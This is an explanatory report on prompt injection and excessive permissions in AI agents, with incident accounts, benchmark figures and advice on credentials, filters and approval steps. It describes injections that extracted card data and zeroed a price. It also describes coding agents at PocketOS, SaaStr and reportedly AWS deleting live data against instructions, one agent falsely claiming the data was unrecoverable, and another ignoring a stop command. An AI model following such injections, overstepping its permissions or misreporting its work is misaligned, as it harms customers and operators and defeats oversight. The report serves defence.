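Ordinary software has largely solved a similar problem. When a shop's website looks up a customer by name, it can send the database a command with a gap for the name, then send the name separately. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a name rather than as part of the command.

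The platform joins the agent's standing instructions, the employee's question and the stored record into one sequence of text, and the language model works out its next words from the whole sequence. Platforms mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the company's instructions more weight than text from a web form. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can be weakened by other text. ShareLeak exploited this by placing text in the comments box that imitated a system message. Capsule found that Copilot Studio had joined this text to the agent's real instructions without cleaning it first.

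Better cleaning would stop that particular imitation. The harder problem is that companies want agents to act on what outsiders write. A support agent is useless if it ignores a message like "please send the replacement to my new address". That message could be a fair request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to, and the words alone often don't show either. Carter Rees, vice president of artificial intelligence at the company Reputation, compares the agent in VentureBeat's report to a "confused deputy", a program whose genuine authority an outsider exploits.

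ForcedLeak was an easier case than the lamp shop's email. Text that a stranger writes in one lead's description should never trigger a search through the other leads, so a narrower query tool could have refused that search without judging the text. In early tests, Noma had also found that the agent would answer general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce, and took this as a sign that nothing restricted the agent to its job.

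### What training and filters add

A developer can train a model to resist prompt injections by exposing it to many of them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. The deploying company benefits when it moves to a newer model trained this way. The training makes the model less likely to follow an injection, but it will still follow some, and these failures are hard to predict.

An input filter examines text before the agent reads it, usually with a second model trained to recognise injections. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it. Filters are good at catching wording used in earlier attacks. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance tested Microsoft's fix for an earlier attack on a Copilot Studio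 agent and inferred that it mainly blocked their own text. Microsoft's injection protections also failed to stop ReLeak. A stricter filter will catch more attacks, but it will also hold up honest customers' messages, such as "please ignore my last email".

An output filter, such as Trusted URLs, examines what the agent is about to send or do. Its advantage over the other two defences is that it doesn't have to recognise the injection. It blocks a forbidden address regardless of why the agent tries to use it. But it covers only the outgoing routes its designers thought of.

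VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published on the effect of added safeguards. In a coding test of Claude Opus 4.8, an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the model alone and 2.09% with safeguards, a drop of more than two-thirds. Safeguards helped much less against repeated attempts on the earlier Opus 4.6, working through a graphical screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

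Persistence matters even more when the attacker adapts. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, so a defence can get an excellent score by blocking everything on the list. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers who could change their attacks to suit each defence got past 12 published defences. A stranger using a web form has less information than these attackers did, because he may see no response when an attempt fails. But the result is a strong reason to ask whether the testers of any filter with a high advertised success rate were allowed to adapt their attacks.

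### How often injection succeeds

Success rates depend on the model, the task, the attacks and the number of tries, so a single figure means little. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides the broadest evidence, from a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The competition covered 41 scenarios where agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

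The same Opus 4.5 did much worse in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, where a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate was probably nine times higher because a benchmark of strong attacks leaves out the many clumsy attempts that lower the average in a public competition.

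Gray Swan also runs a recurring contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several model developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, in which participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. Developers now report results on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from July 2026 for an attacker with 15 attempts:

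| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios either. This is progress, and a team choosing a model for a support inbox should look at such tables, where the gap between the best and worst models is tenfold. But zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% across similar scenarios. Anthropic was also testing its own model, and no deploying company has exactly the tools, instructions and customers that any of these tests assumed.

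### Customers who argue for refunds

Most of these tests involve hidden text. A support agent must also handle customers who argue, lie and try again, and their messages may contain no instruction that a filter would detect.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM built an automated attacker that uses knowledge of a company's refund or cancellation policy to plan how to persuade its agent. This worked better than standard tricks such as emotional pressure, threats or well-known prompts for making a model drop its rules. The simple defences they tried gave some protection, but not enough. Knowing the policy probably helps because a customer who knows which exception the agent may grant can claim to qualify for it. Shops usually publish their refund policies, so this knowledge is easy to get.

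*TACT-Bench* (2026) tests the same problem over a whole conversation. In one scenario, a simulated customer returns a speaker she received as a gift. In the honest version, she asks for the refund on a gift card already on file. In the dishonest version, she asks for it on a new gift card sent to an outside email address, and changes tactics as the agent refuses. At one point she suggests that the agent's copy of her record may be out of date. If every tactic fails, she accepts the authorised refund.

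The benchmark is useful because it pairs an honest customer with a dishonest one. If it contained only attackers, an agent that refused all refunds would look perfectly secure, even though it would fail the honest customer. The dishonest customer risks nothing, since at worst she gets the refund she was owed. Zhang's test used a single message, so it didn't measure what she could gain by sending more.

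### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

PYMNTS reports a 1% attack success rate for Anthropic against an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". At that rate, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 300 attempts a day assumed for the lamp shop, the daily chance is about 95%.

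Which figure matters depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. For the refund agent with a $200 cap, the team should look at the expected number of successes, which at a 1% success rate is three a day, or up to $600. For a sales agent like the one in PipeLeak, the 95% chance of at least one success a day matters more, because a single success could copy every lead in the system.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The published results allow a check, because several give the rate for one attempt as well as for many:

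| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

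The measured rate is lower than the formula predicts every time, probably because an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of an agent's tasks and never works in the other half. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. For a given average, such differences can only lower the chance of success. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who picks a task at random and keeps trying without learning anything.

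This gives a team little reassurance, because it doesn't know whether its agent is in the weak half. If it is, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker who learns from each attempt can also exceed the ceiling. A refusal in a support chat can help the attacker work out what to try next, so the tenth attempt may be far better than the first. The company can also learn from these attempts and block an account after a run of suspicious messages, but only if someone reviews the failed ones.

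Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it. The competition's organisers found strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 behaviours they tested and to several model families. An attacker can also develop the text without testing it on the victim. Noma switched on Web-to-Lead itself, tried out the form's fields and refined its attack. A criminal with his own copy of the platform could do the same, and the company would see only the final attempt, which he already expected to work.

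## How agents come to hold more permission than they need

An outsider whose injection works can do only what the agent's credential permits, but in many companies that is more than the agent's job requires. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of January 2026, which Baron (2026) reports in full, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Most of them agreed only "somewhat", and this was their opinion, since nobody counted the permissions. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. But the respondents worked in IT and security, and their answer is easier to believe because they were criticising systems that they or their colleagues look after.

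An agent can end up with more permission than it needs when someone connects a tool using the most readily available credential, which often belongs to a person or program that needs broader access. Companies probably seldom intend to give an agent such wide powers.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

The builder's own login is the quickest credential to use. In Copilot Studio, a builder can set a tool to sign in with "maker-provided credentials". The agent then reaches the connected service as the builder, no matter who is using it, and Microsoft warns that this can expose too much data or too many capabilities. In a forum thread, Duffy (2026) says he wanted an agent to use his read-only access to ServiceNow, a system that IT departments use for support requests, so that colleagues could get answers from it. A coworker told him about the setting, which worked.

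Anyone who can talk to such an agent can read whatever its builder can read through that tool. ServiceNow's log would presumably list every look-up under Duffy's name. Nobody could change a record through Duffy's access, but a builder in finance might connect a login that can edit suppliers' bank details.

An agent that answers email overnight has no signed-in user whose permissions it could use, so in Copilot Studio it has to run on the builder's credentials, according to *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*.

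A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and it becomes risky when several programs share it. Suppose the lamp shop created a service account years ago for a script that sends orders to the warehouse, later reused it for a script that updates prices, and now gives it to the support agent. The account has every permission any of the three needs, so a customer who misleads the support agent could get it to change the price of a lamp. The log records all three programs under the same account name. If the shop disables the account to stop the agent, the warehouse stops receiving orders.

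Logs like these make it hard to find out what an agent did. Only 32% of Baron's respondents could "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. (The survey's summary turns this into 68% who "cannot clearly distinguish" the two, which drops the "very" and makes the result sound worse. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.)

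A broad, long-lived key is riskier still, because anyone with a copy can use it until it expires or somebody cancels it. Developers may save keys in files on their own machines, where an agent running there can find them. The log may show only that a request used a valid key, and that request could have come from the developer, her agent or a thief.

Companies can limit the danger by rotating keys, or replacing them regularly so that old copies stop working. A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their organisation rotated its agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* describes a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training company, that covered all machine credentials, not only agents'. In that survey, 59% of organisations rotated fewer than half of these credentials each quarter. SANS says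 teams often fear that a new key will break a service account and cause downtime. Rotation doesn't narrow a key's permissions while the key is valid.

An agent can instead act with the permissions of the user it serves, which 23% of Baron's respondents named as the usual arrangement. The user can then do no more through the agent than she could do herself. But anyone who wrote text that the agent reads while serving her may also be able to use her permissions. The log shows her name whether she or an attacker prompted the action, so an employee could face questions about an email that the agent sent because of a prompt injection.

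### The confused deputy

The lamp shop's support agent can become a confused deputy, a program that someone uses to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. The shop's website checks who has signed in, so a stranger can't open another customer's order there, but he can ask the agent about it. The agent's account can open every order, so the order system returns the order even though nothing has checked whether the stranger is allowed to see it.

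A builder's login, a shared account or a broad key can give an agent permissions that the person talking to it lacks, so a stranger may be able to get at a customer's order by asking for it. Limiting the agent to the permissions of the user it is serving prevents this. The stranger could still hide a prompt injection in something the agent reads for a customer or employee who does have access. ForcedLeak, for instance, would still have worked if the agent had been serving a salesperson entitled to see every lead.

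### Tenable's travel agent

In December 2025 the security company Tenable demonstrated a confused deputy that could be built without writing code. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that its researchers made in Copilot Studio and connected to a SharePoint file of fake customers and card details. The agent could create reservations, look them up by number, and update them. The researchers instructed it to verify customers' identities before disclosing or changing anything, according to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*.

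Tenable's researchers first used a direct injection to make the agent list its tools. They then asked for several reservations by number and received the card details stored with each. They had deliberately chosen a tool that fetches one reservation at a time, but the agent called it once for every number.

Another injection made the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0. Tenable had provided the update tool so that customers could change their travel dates or number of guests. But the price was in the same record, so permission to edit the record covered the price too.

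SharePoint had no rule connecting a customer to her own reservation, so the identity check depended entirely on the agent's instructions. A newer model might refuse more of these requests, but it would still have permission to change the price.

No real customer lost anything, since all the data were dummy data. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems, and it built the agent that it attacked, so the test can't show how common such agents are. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) offers some support from real companies, where Microsoft repeatedly sees agents that run with excessive privileges or are open to too many people. (Microsoft is promoting its own detection software there, but it has little reason to exaggerate the faults of agents built with its own product.)

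### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls this problem excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever went wrong with the model. OWASP divides the causes into three, and the travel agent had all of them:

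- **Too many functions.** The agent needed to change dates and guest numbers, but its update tool could change anything in a reservation.
- **Too many permissions.** Its connection to SharePoint could read every customer's card details and write to the price field.
- **Too much autonomy.** The new price took effect without anyone approving it.

The free trip shows how the categories overlap, since the tool included a way to change the price and the connection allowed it. If the team only removes the price from the tool, a colleague may connect another tool next month that can change it. Setting SharePoint to block price changes from the agent's account would stop the new tool too. OWASP recommends doing both, and says the connected system, rather than the model, should control what an agent may do.

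Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the magazine attributes this rise to practitioners' views, so the rise is weak evidence that the harm has grown.

### Production systems deleted without an attacker

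The best-documented damage from excess permissions comes from coding agents that nobody attacked. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its live database on April 24, 2026.

The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent searched for a key that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the live database.

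This took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared too, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars.

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's programming interface treated the agent's request like any other because it carried a valid key. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, according to its *Undoable deletes* (2026).

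Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's keys give. Crane wrote that every key is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab said that Railway also offered keys for a single workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. A key for the staging environment alone should have prevented the loss. But the narrower keys he lists only restrict where they work, and he mentions limits on particular operations only for outside apps that act for a user. So a key for the live project could presumably still have deleted the database, even if PocketOS wanted it only for domains. Crane was probably wrong that Railway offered no narrower keys, but right that he couldn't easily get the one he needed.

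Crane also blames Cursor, because the agent had rules against taking unrequested destructive actions. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause. The deletion request and the key's permissions are much firmer evidence, and both companies agree on them.

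An earlier deletion, in July 2025, involved Replit, whose agent builds applications from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app for its business community. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capitals, not to change anything. The agent also claimed that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

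The agent could delete the database because the app used the same one for development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

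Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), for a December 2025 disruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, had reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system for 13 hours. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* recounts that report. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length.

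Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. In *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made this mistake, but objects that an agent made it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the tool.

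The two explanations are compatible. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro made a bad choice and the permissions allowed it to take effect. Amazon responded by tightening access, including mandatory peer review for production access, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says was not required before. Railway and Replit also changed what their systems allow. Restricting access makes sense even for someone who blames the agent, because a company using somebody else's model can change the agent's credentials but can do little about its judgement. At PocketOS and SaaStr, the agents already had instructions that should have stopped them.

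### Narrower credentials and their costs

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own identity. If the lamp shop creates a separate account for its support agent, it can tell the agent's actions from the warehouse script's in the log, and it can disable one without stopping the other. It can also remove the agent's permission to change prices without breaking the script that updates them. In Baron's survey, 36% of organisations gave agents dedicated identities.

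Giving an agent a separate account takes setup time. Of the respondents who could estimate the work of setting up and maintaining a typical agent's authentication, about 40% said four days or more, which is long compared with the afternoon it can take to build an agent. An agent with its own account can still be a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, if a shop's support agent can open every order, a stranger can ask it about someone else's order.

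Running the agent with the permissions of the user it serves closes that route. If Tenable's travel customers had to sign in and could open only their own bookings in the reservation system, a request for other people's reservations would fail however often the agent called the tool. Since August 25, 2026, administrators have been able to block builders' credentials in Copilot Studio so that agents must use each user's own, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio. The control is off by default.

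Having users sign in so that an agent acts with their own permissions makes the product less convenient. Microsoft says agents ask users to sign in again whenever their access expires or a service revokes it, and the arrangement doesn't work on some channels, including mobile apps. It also rules out agents that run in the background. A shop that answers customers by email would have to send them to a sign-in page first, and some would give up. Indirect injection remains possible, and the attacker could use the customer's permissions. A customer could also still get a free trip by setting the price to $0, because she is editing her own reservation.

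With field-level write access, the reservation system would let the agent change the dates and the number of guests but not the price. Tenable recommends such limits even if a company has to split its data into separate stores to get them. That may take much longer than building the agent did, and the limits will repeatedly block new features. If a customer adds a spa day, for example, the price has to change, so the team needs a separate function that calculates the new price from a fixed list.

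An attacker can still put harmful values in the permitted fields, for instance by moving a stranger's holiday to the wrong week. A customer might also book a cheap week in February and move it to August, keeping the February price if the system doesn't recalculate it. Narrower credentials also wouldn't reduce the refund agent's estimated losses, because it needs permission to issue refunds to do its job.

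Short-lived task credentials make keys left in files less dangerous. PocketOS could have used a key that allowed only domain changes and expired after ten minutes. The key would then have been useless to the agent that later found it in PocketOS's files. Railway has a connection for agents that works partly like this. The user signs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach, and the agent receives a short-lived key that it doesn't have to store in a file.

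Short-lived keys make the company depend on the service that issues them, and if that service fails, its agents stop. A long task may outlast its key. Somebody also has to decide in advance which permissions each task needs, and if they choose too few, the agent fails halfway through. Expiry gives no protection while the key is valid, and serious damage can take only seconds. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and an injection that arrives during a task can make the agent use its key immediately.

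Separate test and production accounts suit agents that write code or manage infrastructure. Replit now gives every published app a development database and a production database. Its agent can edit only the development one, according to Replit's *Development and production*. This setup means paying for two databases and keeping the test one realistic enough to be useful. Some faults appear only with live data, so Replit lets the agent read, but not change, a copy of the production data. A prompt injection could therefore still expose customers' details if the agent has a way to send them out.

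Mistakes made in testing can also reach production. When a user publishes an app, Replit repeats in the production database any structural changes the agent made in the development database, which may include deleting a column that holds live data. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on the user understanding the warning. Separating the environments also fails if credentials available in testing work in production. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it found a key that also worked in production.

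## Where limits and approvals have to be placed

In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts with the help of Meta's AI support assistant. They asked it for a password reset and gave their own email address, and Instagram sent the reset link there without checking that the address belonged to the account. The company lacked a working rule about where reset links could go. Narrower permissions would not have solved this, because sending the links was one of the assistant's functions.

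### The Instagram account takeovers

The assistant belonged to High Touch Support, a tool for people who are locked out of their accounts. The main events were:

- **March 2026:** Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including password resets, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Telegram users were discussing the flaw from that month on, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.
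- **April 17:** The breach began, by the date in Meta's filing with Maine's attorney general.
- **May 31:** Instructions for the attack spread widely on Telegram. Meta discovered the flaw, disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the same day.
- **June 5:** Meta wrote to state attorneys general.
- **June 19:** This is the date the filing gives for notifying users.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the count an upper bound because some of those people may have been recovering their own accounts.

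Internal documents contain a larger figure. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts and hackers breached 20,000 of them. The other 14,000 may be accounts for which a link went out but nobody got in, though the article doesn't explain the gap. The filing could also omit some victims if the abuse began before April 17, which is possible given the talk on Telegram in March.

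Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, stopped the takeovers for users who had switched it on. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers said they could still request a reset for a protected account but couldn't log in afterwards. Instagram's login system enforced this check no matter what the assistant had sent.

### Whose check failed

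Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". That code should have compared the address with the one on the account. Much of the press blamed the chatbot instead. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot, and a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared it to a human support employee fooled by a persuasive caller.

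The evidence mostly supports Meta's account of where the fault was. The published accounts describe a plain request, with no hidden instruction or clever argument. The hackers did disguise their location, but Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reports that they did so to avoid triggering Instagram's automatic protections, which are separate from the model. A model that resisted every known injection might well have passed on the same request, since a locked-out owner asks for the same thing. Meta also planned to fix the address check in the recovery system before switching the tool back on.

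But the tool "functioned as intended" only if we count it as ending where the assistant hands over the request. Meta had connected the assistant to the recovery system and offered it to the public, so anyone could reach the faulty code by chatting, and the support service as a whole gave people's accounts to strangers.

Meta hasn't published how its teams divided the work, but this kind of flaw easily arises when two teams each rely on the other's check. The team building an assistant can reasonably assume that the recovery system will reject an unknown address, while the recovery team can reasonably assume that an internal tool has identified the user before requesting a reset. Both teams then see the feature work in a demonstration, because an honest tester enters the right address.

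To find the gap, someone has to request a link to a wrong address and see whether the link arrives. OpenAI recommends testing both normal use and realistic failures at the boundary where the control should act. The teams also need to agree in writing which system refuses the wrong address. Otherwise, each team can test its own part and find nothing wrong.

A strict address check turns away some honest people, because users often get locked out when they lose access to an old email account. They need another way to prove who they are, perhaps to an employee, but victims told 404 Media that they couldn't reach one. Meta still has good reason to want automated recovery. It says its agents helped bring about a 30% increase last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

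### Four places for one rule

The lamp shop could put the rule "refund no more than the order value, to the original card" in the agent's instructions, in a filter around the model, in the tool, or in the payment system. Suppose a customer paid $80 for a lamp, and an attacker has tricked the agent into trying to refund $800 to the attacker's own card.

A limit written in the agent's instructions is text that the model reads along with everything else. If the attacker convinces the model that this refund is an exception, or that the lamp cost $800, the agent issues the refund.

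The model's own judgment of what is harmful isn't a dependable limit either. *SEAM* (2026) describes agents that refuse a harmful action when someone states the harm, but carry it out when the evidence appears only on screens they view during the task. In one set of tests, an agent running a DeepSeek model always loaded the page with the decisive fact before acting, yet still completed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. The shop should still write the instruction, because it prevents ordinary errors and helps the agent explain the policy to customers.

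**A filter around the model.** An output filter could use a second model to check each proposed refund. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this kind that Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The filter reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can mislead it. It still missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

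A shop can't copy this design unchanged. Claude Code's filter checks the user's messages for permission because the user is the developer who owns the project. In a support chat, the user is the customer and may be the attacker. The filter also needs the lamp's $80 price. If the shop gives it the order record and has ordinary code compare the two amounts, the check becomes reliable, but it no longer depends on a model's judgement and might as well be part of the tool.

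**The tool.** The refund tool can accept only an order number and look up the amount and card itself. The agent then can't enter $800 or a different card. If the shop gives partial refunds, the tool needs an amount field and has to check the amount against the payment. These limits hold even when an attacker has deceived the model, unless the agent has another way to move money. As with the travel agent's price field, the agent could bypass them through a second tool, or with a stray key like the one PocketOS's agent found.

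The payment system can refuse any refund that goes to a different card or exceeds what remains of the customer's payment after earlier refunds. This rule applies to every tool, script and employee. The payment system should check refunds against its own record of the payment, because an agent with write access to orders could first change the lamp's price to $800. If the shop's payment provider doesn't offer such a rule, the shop can put a small program in front of the provider and give that program the only credential that can issue refunds.

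| Where the shop puts the rule | What the attacker gets | How the rule can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | $800 | The model makes an exception |
| Filter using a second model | Usually nothing, sometimes $800 | The filter misjudges the case |
| Refund tool | Nothing | Another tool or a stray key goes around it |
| Payment system | Nothing | The agent can change the data the rule uses |

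In the last two rows, the worst a deceived agent can do is refund $80 to the customer who paid it. OpenAI also advises, in general terms, placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. It treats a reviewing model as an advisory check that can recommend escalation but should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

Some rules can't be enforced by any single system. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then sends to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the attachment looks ordinary, so the email system has no basis for blocking the message.

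Hossain and colleagues built a gate that records which data each file came from and blocks any action that would break the user's rule. In 120 attack runs with one agent, the gate reduced runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6, while completed honest tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But the gate depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some records and had the gate block whatever it couldn't trace, the agent completed only 77% of honest tasks. Few product teams could build such a gate, so it is usually simpler to keep the raw invoices away from an agent that can send email.

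### What an approval step needs

The payment system can check the amount and the card for a refund, but it can't check whether a lamp arrived broken. An approval step lets an employee decide whether to issue the refund.

The payment system has to enforce the approval step for refunds. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it may not ask when it has been deceived. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A shop's payment system should therefore hold each refund until an employee accepts it through her own login, which the agent can't use.

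OpenAI says reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not just the name of a familiar service. Hossain and colleagues measured how much such information helps. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
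| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer harmful requests when the screen gave them more information. It is less clear that stating the consequence helps, because the study was too small to rule out that the last two screens work equally well. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

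For the lamp, the screen might show a refund of $80 to the card used for the purchase, a courier's record of delivery, no returned parcel, and two earlier refunds to the same customer this month. These facts should come from the shop's systems, because a summary by the agent could repeat whatever the attacker told it. The approval should apply only to the refund on the screen, so that the payment system requires a new approval if the amount or card changes afterwards.

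The shop also has to decide which refunds need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests classifying actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow harmless ones, and a person decides the rest. The shop could refuse every refund to a new card, automatically refund up to $50 to the original card, and have an employee decide on larger refunds.

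Customers can split refunds to stay under a threshold, so the shop could also require approval when refunds to one customer reach a certain total. It could do the same when somebody has recently changed the account's contact details.

Drafting needs fewer approvals than sending. A support agent can have permission to save replies as drafts but not to send them, so that an employee can correct any mistakes they find first. Refunds can work the same way if the agent can only add proposed refunds to a queue. For code, OpenAI recommends that agents be allowed to propose changes but not put them into production. This safeguard is lost if the company later lets the agent send drafts that nobody has opened within an hour, which might seem like a small convenience when the queue gets long.

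### How often people approve without looking

An approval step also depends on the reviewer's attention. Anthropic has published the largest measurements, from Claude Code, which can ask for its user's approval before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post gave 93%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But many have turned off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

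Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

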